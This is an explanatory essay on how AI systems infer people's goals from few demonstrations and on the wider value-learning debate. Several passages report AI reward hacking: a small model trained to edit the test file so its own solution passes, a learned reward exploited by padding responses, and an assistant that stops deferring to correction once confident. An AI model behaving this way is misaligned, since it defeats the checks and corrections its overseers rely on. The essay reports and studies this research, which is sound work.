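Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems. A hundred people each judged 15 puzzles of the same kind. The last column gives the share of the right keys and doors that each one chose to help with.

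| Who judged | Probability given to the right gem | Right help chosen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% |
| People | 67% | 85% |
| CLIPS with words only | 55% | 83% |
| CLIPS with actions only | 31% | 40% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 26% |

Guessing would give the right gem a probability of 25%. Nobody could reach 100%, because some puzzles have more than one gem that fits. Actions alone help little in these puzzles, but they help a lot when combined with an instruction. The same was true in 25 simulated household problems with 6 to 12 possible tasks. CLIPS gave the right task a probability of 63%, compared with 37% using only words and 25% using only actions.

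GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, saw only the last frame of each puzzle and answered once, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The comparisons between versions of CLIPS are more useful because they change one thing at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much time the help saved using a simulated partner who follows the joint plan, and some people would be less cooperative.

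CLIPS can work in any layout that its designers have described in its planning language, and it needs no earlier demonstrations. However, it checks every goal on its list one by one and starts by treating them all as equally likely. It also never asks questions, because its rule for choosing actions assumes that the uncertainty will be gone after the next move and therefore assigns no value to gathering information.

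### A house nobody has described

An assistant can't check goals one by one when there are too many to list. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. It uses a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft, in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Both earn a point for each block placed or removed correctly and lose one for each mistake.

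PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned almost nothing useful here. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. The researchers attribute this to PPO having to learn both what the house looks like and how to act on that knowledge at the same time, from a very noisy score.

AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict four things: which actions look promising, how many points are still to come, which type of block belongs in each place, and what the person will do next. The search uses the last two predictions to simulate how each action would turn out. Suppose the network gives an 80% chance that a wall block belongs somewhere and a 20% chance that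 the place stays empty. Placing the block then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the chance were 40%, the average would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to dig the foundation until the person had built more, because digging takes very little knowledge of the house.

The first tests used a simulated person that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to imitate recorded players. Each result is an average over 1,000 games with houses the assistant had not seen in training.

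| Who builds | Actions by the simulated person | House finished | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 200 | 70.8% | none |
| With the best PPO assistant | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The simulated person did about a fifth less work, and more of the house got built. In a smaller test, a version of the assistant without memory contributed nothing, which suggests that AssistanceZero relies on the person's earlier actions as well as on what houses usually look like.

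Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an experienced human player as the helper. Each person built the same house every time, after a practice round. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. The way AssistanceZero handled corrections impressed several of them. When the walls were too high and the person broke a block or two off the top, it removed the other excess blocks.

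A correction like that is few-shot inference in the ordinary sense, since one or two actions changed the assistant's view of the whole wall. The assistant first needed about eight million steps of simulated play to learn to do this. The imitator's examples of good assistance came from only nine recorded sessions, so its poor rating doesn't show that imitation must fail. The study also didn't test RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply to a two-player game.

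The test houses were new but closely resembled the training houses. Both came from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked. The researchers shrank the larger ones to fit into a space of 9 by 8 by 8 blocks. The rules and the types of block also stayed the same. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals would look nothing like a house. In training, the assistant learned a prior over the kind of house people build in Minecraft. The tests show that this prior works for more houses of that kind, but not how the assistant would cope with someone who wanted a bridge.

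### Partners the helper has not met

An assistant also has to work with people it hasn't encountered before. Researchers have studied this problem most in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver soup. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues showed that agents trained only with copies of themselves played very well together but much worse with people. A copy's moves are always predictable to the agent, so it never learns to deal with a partner who hesitates or takes another route. Agents trained with a model learned from recordings of human play did better with people.

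Many later projects trained agents with a wider range of partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues instead kept a single training partner and varied the Overcooked kitchens. Their generator can produce billions of layouts, and an agent trained on them cooperated better with unfamiliar people than competing methods did. An agent that can't memorise a route has to learn more general habits. But both cooks in Overcooked know they share the goal of delivering soup, so the game tests coordination much more than goal inference.

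The choice of simulated person also mattered a great deal for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people, six of them from recordings of five people playing, trained an assistant with each, and then paired every assistant with every simulated person.

Two of the eight simulated people learned without recordings, by practising building houses as efficiently as they could, and one of those two roughly followed the Boltzmann rule. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and they predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with them did worst. The simulated people that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors added up. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined imitation with planning. One of those simulated people finished 26% of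 a house in three minutes.

This is a practical drawback of inverse planning's assumption that people act rationally. An assistant that expects an efficient builder will misread a person who wanders off to look at the roof. The test with new partners was limited because all the imitating models learned from the same five people.

### Knowing what someone thinks and acting on it

In Xu and colleagues' household tests, models had more trouble inferring a person's preference than planning with it. Several studies from 2026 report the opposite problem, in which models understand a person but don't act on that understanding. This evidence is mostly about people's beliefs rather than their goals.

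*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes explicit theory of mind, which is naming a mental state, from applied theory of mind, which is using that mental state to predict or judge behaviour. One of its four tests, SimpleToM, uses very short stories in which someone lacks a piece of information. For example, a shopper takes a carton of sour milk to the till. The three questions, each with two possible answers, are whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether what she did was reasonable.

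Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got the first kind of question right 99.4% of the time, the second 28.9% and the third 26.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model was making a systematic error on the second and third kinds. It tended to predict that people would act on information they didn't have. Its overall score of 51.5% is close to chance only because it averages one very high score with two low ones.

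The researchers considered whether the model lacked the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or had the ability and failed to use it. Reminding it of the person's mental state raised its score on predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model could nearly always work out that mental state itself, so the result suggests that it had the ability and failed to use it. Briefly training a few of the model's weights on a related question and its answer brought the score to 69.7%, though most of the gain came from the reminder.

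The repair worked inconsistently. When the researchers put a solved example in the prompt instead, the score for predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but the score for judging behaviour fell to 14.0%. The gap also varied by test. It was never more than 8.5 points on OpenToM, another set of stories, and on DynToM, where beliefs change over time, one model did better at applying mental states than at identifying them. All three models in the study were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

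### Looking for the missing link inside the model

If a model infers what a person believes but doesn't use it when acting, the belief should still be detectable inside the model. Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, looked for such beliefs in four small models that take in images. They used a cooperative task in which two agents hold levers that keep gates open while a third walks through. A lever-holder should let go only after seeing the third agent pass. The researchers showed the models 444 scenarios, each in two versions, with the gate either in or out of the lever-holder's view.

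A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity could tell a correct statement about what the agent saw from its opposite with 78% to 94% accuracy. But all four models almost always said to keep holding when asked whether a lever-holder should let go. Twelve different prompts, including some with worked examples, did not fix this.

The researchers then pushed the activity directly towards or away from the pattern that represented the belief. For one of the lever-holders, this switched, in 15% to 41% of scenarios, the answer about what the agent saw. It switched the answer about what to do in no scenarios for two of the models and in about 5% for the other two. Majumdar and colleagues call this a routing failure, meaning that the model stores the belief but the part that chooses an action doesn't read it.

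The study's own control makes that diagnosis less certain. The researchers also pushed the models along the pattern for the right action, which should be the most likely to change the answer about what to do, but it changed none of the answers in any of the four models. So the method may be bad at changing that answer, whatever pattern it uses. The models also did poorly on the belief question. When the traveller passed out of view, they usually answered that the agent had seen it, and were right only 2% to 31% of the time. The finding that the models' choices ignored what the agent had seen is solid, but the explanation for it is still open.

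### Two boxes and a guide

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested something close to teaching. Two simulated characters stand in a room with two boxes, one containing money. One character, the guide, knows which box it is and has to either help or mislead the other player over ten rounds through movement, gaze and facial expression. They also speak every third round. At the end, the box nearest the other player opens.

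Eleven models, with up to 15 billion parameters, each played 200 games. Most failed as guides because their movements and gaze didn't point consistently to either box. InternVL-14B, an exception, moved and looked towards the correct box when it was supposed to help. But the other player failed to read these signals, and its final choice was almost unrelated to them. Telling the guide to think about what the other player believed made no reliable difference.

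PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-built module that represents beliefs and links them to actions, succeeded in every condition. When it was supposed to deceive, the other player tended to go to the wrong box. The researchers conclude that an explicit link between belief and action may be enough for tasks like this one. Training two of the other models to copy its actions step by step didn't give them the same skill. The researchers suggest rewarding a model for the result of the whole game instead.

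The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. Yan and colleagues didn't measure what each player believed about the other, so some of the failures may have started with a wrong belief or with misreading the picture. In fact, one model gave clearer signals when the researchers replaced its view of the room with a blank image. They also didn't test people, and it isn't obvious how well strangers would read a cartoon figure's gaze.

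### When larger models have to act

The models tested in EnactToM, the household benchmark described earlier, are much larger. On its hard tasks, they were far better at answering questions about one another's knowledge than at completing the task, partly because of how the benchmark selects those tasks. On the standard tasks, they were sometimes better at completing the task. Gemini Flash completed the standard tasks in 42.5% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the knowledge questions correctly. On the hard tasks, it completed 4.2% and answered 42.5% correctly. The size and direction of the gap between the two scores therefore seem to depend on which tasks the benchmark includes.

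Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In eight cases, an agent did its part of the job but never told the teammate who needed to know. In seven, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after the teammate had acted on a wrong guess. In one game, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to someone it couldn't reach, then sent irrelevant information to the teammate it could reach. The researchers think models can reason about each of these facts separately but don't keep track of them all as the game goes on.

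*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that capable models can act on what others believe. It reverses the Sally-Anne test by giving the model a goal such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The model has to achieve this by sending people in and out of rooms and moving things while they are away. Each task has a matching version in which the model reads a story and answers questions about who believes what. The table covers the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

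| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The three models in the middle show a large gap between answering and acting, but GPT-5 shows none. It failed the questions on 74 of the tasks that it completed by acting, so a model can complete a task without being able to answer the questions about it. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 is different, but they suggest that training models to work as agents may make them better at problems presented as agent tasks.

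Forty people did the same tasks by dragging figures around a screen, after passing two simple ones to qualify. Only GPT-5 outperformed them, though its results varied more between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. Both people and models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. This is mildly reassuring about deception, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

GPT-5.4, a later model, completed only 17.5% of attempts at EnactToM's standard tasks, probably because those tasks require more of the model. In EnactToM, each player lacks information that the others have, can send only a few messages, and has to rely on teammates who make their own decisions. In Slater and colleagues' rooms, people move only when the model sends them. People in a real house move on their own, so someone may walk back into the kitchen while the helper is still hiding her birthday cake.

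## Whether value learning requires few-shot goal inference

Inferring a goal from a few actions and then acting on it is difficult enough that designers have good reason to look for a way around it. A system could instead learn what people want from books, from millions of ratings or by asking questions. The argument that it needs few-shot goal inference anyway has four premises:

1. Nobody can write down everything that people want.
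2. People's behaviour contains information about what they want that their instructions leave out.
3. AI systems will have to act in situations that their training did not cover.
4. In such a situation, a system has little evidence about what the particular person wants.

So a system that learns what people want must be able to infer goals from little evidence and carry them over to new situations.

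The example of the woman with the plums fits all four premises. No list of household rules would include all her habits, she doesn't mention rinsing when she asks for "some fruit", the kitchen is new, and the helper has seen her cut fruit on two mornings. But each premise is open to an objection that narrows the conclusion.

### What people have already written down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, wrote in its 2017 technical agenda that nobody could plausibly write out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine can use, even for simple tasks. It compared this to recognising cats in photographs, which a system can learn to do from examples even though nobody can program a rule for it.

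Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes this passage and argues that GPT-4 had already learned much of what was missing. He distinguishes between understanding what people value, giving a usable answer when someone asks how good an outcome is, and actually aiming at good outcomes. He thinks GPT-4 was close to answering such questions about as well as an average person, but he doesn't claim that it cared about the outcomes.

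One of Barnett's examples comes from a talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, who compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. GPT-4 generally did what Barnett meant instead of what he literally asked, and he didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail at anything like the cauldron task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that he had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to make a system pursue them, and complex goals are harder to instil than simple ones. Another critic objected that a program that asks GPT-4 what is good is no more of a breakthrough than one that calls a random phone number and asks whoever answers. A commenter who agreed with Barnett answered that a stranger would lack context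 and be too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that decides.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much the premise matters, not about the premise itself. Barnett accepts that nobody can program human values by hand, and Yudkowsky accepts that a system can learn to predict them. But text mostly shows what people in general value. A model with the judgement of an average person would say that fruit doesn't belong on a bed, which is wrong for the simulated person who keeps it there. In the same household tests, GPT-5.5 could guess most of the handling and storage rules without any demonstrations, but few of the rules about the order of tasks. Text therefore greatly reduces what a system has to infer from demonstrations about common habits, but helps much less with personal ones.

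### Preferences that people construct as they choose

Behaviour can fill that gap only if it reflects stable preferences. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments that cast doubt on whether it does. In one, at a Las Vegas casino, people chose between two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. The researchers also asked for the lowest price at which each person would sell each bet. Of the people who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

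An observer would infer that these people preferred the safer bet if shown only their choices, and the riskier bet if shown only the prices they put on the bets. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with an experiment that used stronger incentives and other controls, but they got the same result. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, so the method of asking affects what they prefer.

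The pattern is at least regular. In a later study, about 90% of the reversals came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and most of those came from people overpricing the long shot. An observer could correct for this, as Evans and colleagues' model corrects for temptation, but it would first have to decide whether the choice or the price reflects what the person really prefers. That can't be determined from the data.

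Slovic applies his conclusion to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Preference reversals disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has rinsed her fruit for twenty years probably has a settled preference about it. But the case for few-shot inference concerns unfamiliar situations, where people are least likely to have settled preferences, so this objection is the most damaging one.

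*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this question by arguing that people build their preferences from reasons and values, and that a system should learn those reasons and values. In the paper's model, a person judges the options by several standards, weighs the standards against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Suppose a woman chose her last flat because it was near her mother. A system that knows this can tell which facts about a new flat will matter to her, even if she has never compared the two flats.

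People sometimes have no settled way to weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who could stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security but no political freedom. She may have no hidden ranking of these options for a helper to infer, in which case the helper would do better to help her think than to guess. They also doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about people's reasons, and suggest that language models could supply some of the missing knowledge about what words like "helpful" mean. On this view, behaviour is informative partly because text helps to interpret it.

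### Tools that stay within their training

Designers can also avoid unfamiliar situations by building narrower systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a learned reward function is good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how they would trade quality against cost or time against comfort. If the function is wrong, the damage is limited because the system does nothing outside its task. They also think it plausible that developers could build economically transformative AI by combining such tools.

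But many AI companies want to build general assistants. A reward model trained on questions such as how well a response follows the instructions is unlikely to be reliable outside that context, and it doesn't represent what is good for the user overall. Training on more situations helps, but even a grocery-buying tool will get new customers, and ordinary things can combine into an unfamiliar situation, as the plums and the foot pedal did. How much few-shot inference AI systems need therefore depends partly on what people build.

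### Asking and being corrected

A system with little evidence about a person's goals can often get more by asking a quick question, such as "Should I rinse these?" If the aim is only to prevent harm, a stop button requires no inference about goals.

A helper will only ask about rinsing the plums, though, if it suspects that rinsing might matter. Demonstrations can also reduce the number of questions it needs to ask. With 1,000 equally likely goals, and ideal yes-or-no questions that each halve the list, the helper needs about ten questions, more than most people would tolerate about a bowl of plums. If a few demonstrations have already cut the list to 20, it needs four or five.

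The answers may also depend on how the helper asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate, although both give the same information. They conclude that asking about a preference helps to form it, and that AI systems that people use for a long time will shape what those people want. If an assistant suggests the quick option every evening, its user may come to prefer that option.

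A system also has to interpret the corrections it gets, as AssistanceZero did when a player lowered part of a wall. So asking questions and accepting corrections makes few-shot inference easier but doesn't remove the need for it.

Researchers also dispute whether a system that learns goals will stay open to correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes MIRI's criticism of Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which favours assistance games. In such a game, the assistant defers to the person because it may learn about the goal from her reactions. Once it is confident about the goal, even wrongly, it has little left to learn from her and less reason to defer. The post's caricature is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so its uncertainty doesn't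 protect anyone. Correction is a dependable safeguard only if the system accepts it even when confident, and skill at inferring goals doesn't guarantee that.

### Knowing a goal and adopting it

A system could understand what its developers intended without being motivated to do it. A con artist, for example, has to work out quickly what a stranger wants, but uses that knowledge to cheat them. MIRI's 2017 agenda makes a similar point using evolution. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway.

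*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a model drifting from a written goal. A 3-billion-parameter language model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by filling in a solution file, and to return a separate test file unchanged. During training, it earned a reward whenever its solution passed the test file it returned, and it learned to edit the test. The instructions stated the task, so the model had nothing to infer, but the training rewarded cheating. Versions trained first to copy worked examples and then on this reward cheated more than 96% of the time.

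It isn't clear what would show that a language model has adopted a goal. One commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another, Vojta Kovařík, thinks that current models care about people's preferences, and that the problem is to make powerful systems care robustly. He means that they should have no competing aims, generalise correctly, and keep caring when much more optimisation goes into their behaviour.

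Developers trying to tell whether a model will generalise correctly face the same ambiguity as the observers in the lit corridor example. A model that behaves well throughout training may have adopted the intended goal, or another goal that leads to the same actions there.

### A smoker who wants to quit

A helper can also infer a goal correctly, adopt it, and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a woman who wants to quit smoking walks to the shop every evening and buys cigarettes. A helper watching her correctly infers that her goal is to get cigarettes, and grows more certain with each trip. If it adopts that goal, it will get cigarettes for her even though she wants to quit.

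Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers. The woman feels an urge to smoke, and her practical goal is to reach the shop before it closes. She also sees herself as someone who is giving up smoking, and she values her health. Her walks to the shop are good evidence of the urge and the practical goal, but they reveal little about her self-image or her values.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn values explicitly in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their model gives each value its own reward function and each person a set of weights for how much each value counts. They start from a list of the relevant values and have tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

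The smoker shows a limit of this approach. If a cigarette scores +1 for comfort and −1 for health, her purchases imply that she gives comfort more weight, which she would deny. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that values are the main guide to behaviour, and her smoking violates that assumption.

An observer can learn more about a smoker's goals from her attempts to limit her access to cigarettes than from her purchases. Some economic models of temptation are based on how people choose which options to have available later. Someone who is happy to smoke has no reason to make cigarettes harder to get, but a reluctant smoker might give her bank card to a friend before the evening. Suppose that 20% of reluctant smokers would do this in a given month, and 1% of contented ones. Seeing a smoker do it once then favours reluctance by 20 to 1. If both kinds of smoker buy cigarettes every evening,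 a whole month of purchases doesn't favour either explanation. So a few demonstrations can reveal a value the person endorses, provided they include actions that distinguish the two explanations and the observer has considered that she might be fighting a temptation.

Someone still has to decide that the woman's wishes when she hands over the card count for more than her wishes in the shop, which is another normative assumption. A common suggestion is to aim for what she would want if she were better informed. That works for a smoker who doesn't know the risks, but this woman already knows them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when people's preferences adapt to an addictive environment, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. They propose instead that an AI should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include supporting a person's values without manipulating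 or restricting her. Such an assistant would presumably remind her of her plan without removing the cigarettes.

### Demonstrations in the training of language models

Developers try to teach language models standards of this kind during training, and demonstrations are one of several ways they do it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. A model first learns to predict text, more than 15 trillion tokens of it in the case of Llama 3. It then learns to imitate demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a good response. People write most of these, but sometimes a stronger model does. After that, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well. The reward model usually assumes that

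P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the reward for a response. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so it can misread people's systematic errors just as it does in a maze.

Developers also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the revisions. For mathematics and code, automatic checks can supply the reward.

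Imitation produces a model that responds like the demonstrators but no explicit reward, and some recent work uses inverse reinforcement learning to get one. Damani and colleagues train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human-written answers from the language model's own. The language model's reward is

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × (discriminator's probability that a human wrote it)

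A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, even if it looks like a human wrote it. Training with 22,000 human-written bug fixes as demonstrations raised a model's success at fixing programs from 50% to 65%, and its edits stayed about as small as a human programmer's. A model trained only on the checks was about as accurate, but it tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to. In the arithmetic puzzles, the method cut cheating to about 1%, although it used demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, a tenth of which involved cheating.

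In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward without any automatic check. Their discriminator receives only eight features of each response, such as its length and another model's rating of its helpfulness. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments, half of them for adults and half for children. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original 3-billion-parameter model.

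| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Imitation, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

Imitation did better than the learned reward with many demonstrations and worse with fewer. This fits the idea that learning a reward makes better use of limited evidence, although the margins of error overlap slightly for the smaller set of demonstrations.

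The learned reward was also easy to exploit. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted it only once, the model that had started with imitation learned to raise its score by writing longer responses. Their average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the model's win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the reward during training prevented this. The original reward had separated the demonstrations from the model's early responses well enough, but it became unreliable once the model's behavior changed.

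Even 500 demonstrations are far too many to count as few-shot, and these show a model how an assistant should answer adults or children in general. The comparisons in ordinary training don't reveal much about individual users either, because the people who make them mostly judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful. A deployed model has to use the conversation to work out what one particular person wants, usually without further training. The household tests, which put three episodes in a prompt, are closer to that situation than any of these training methods.
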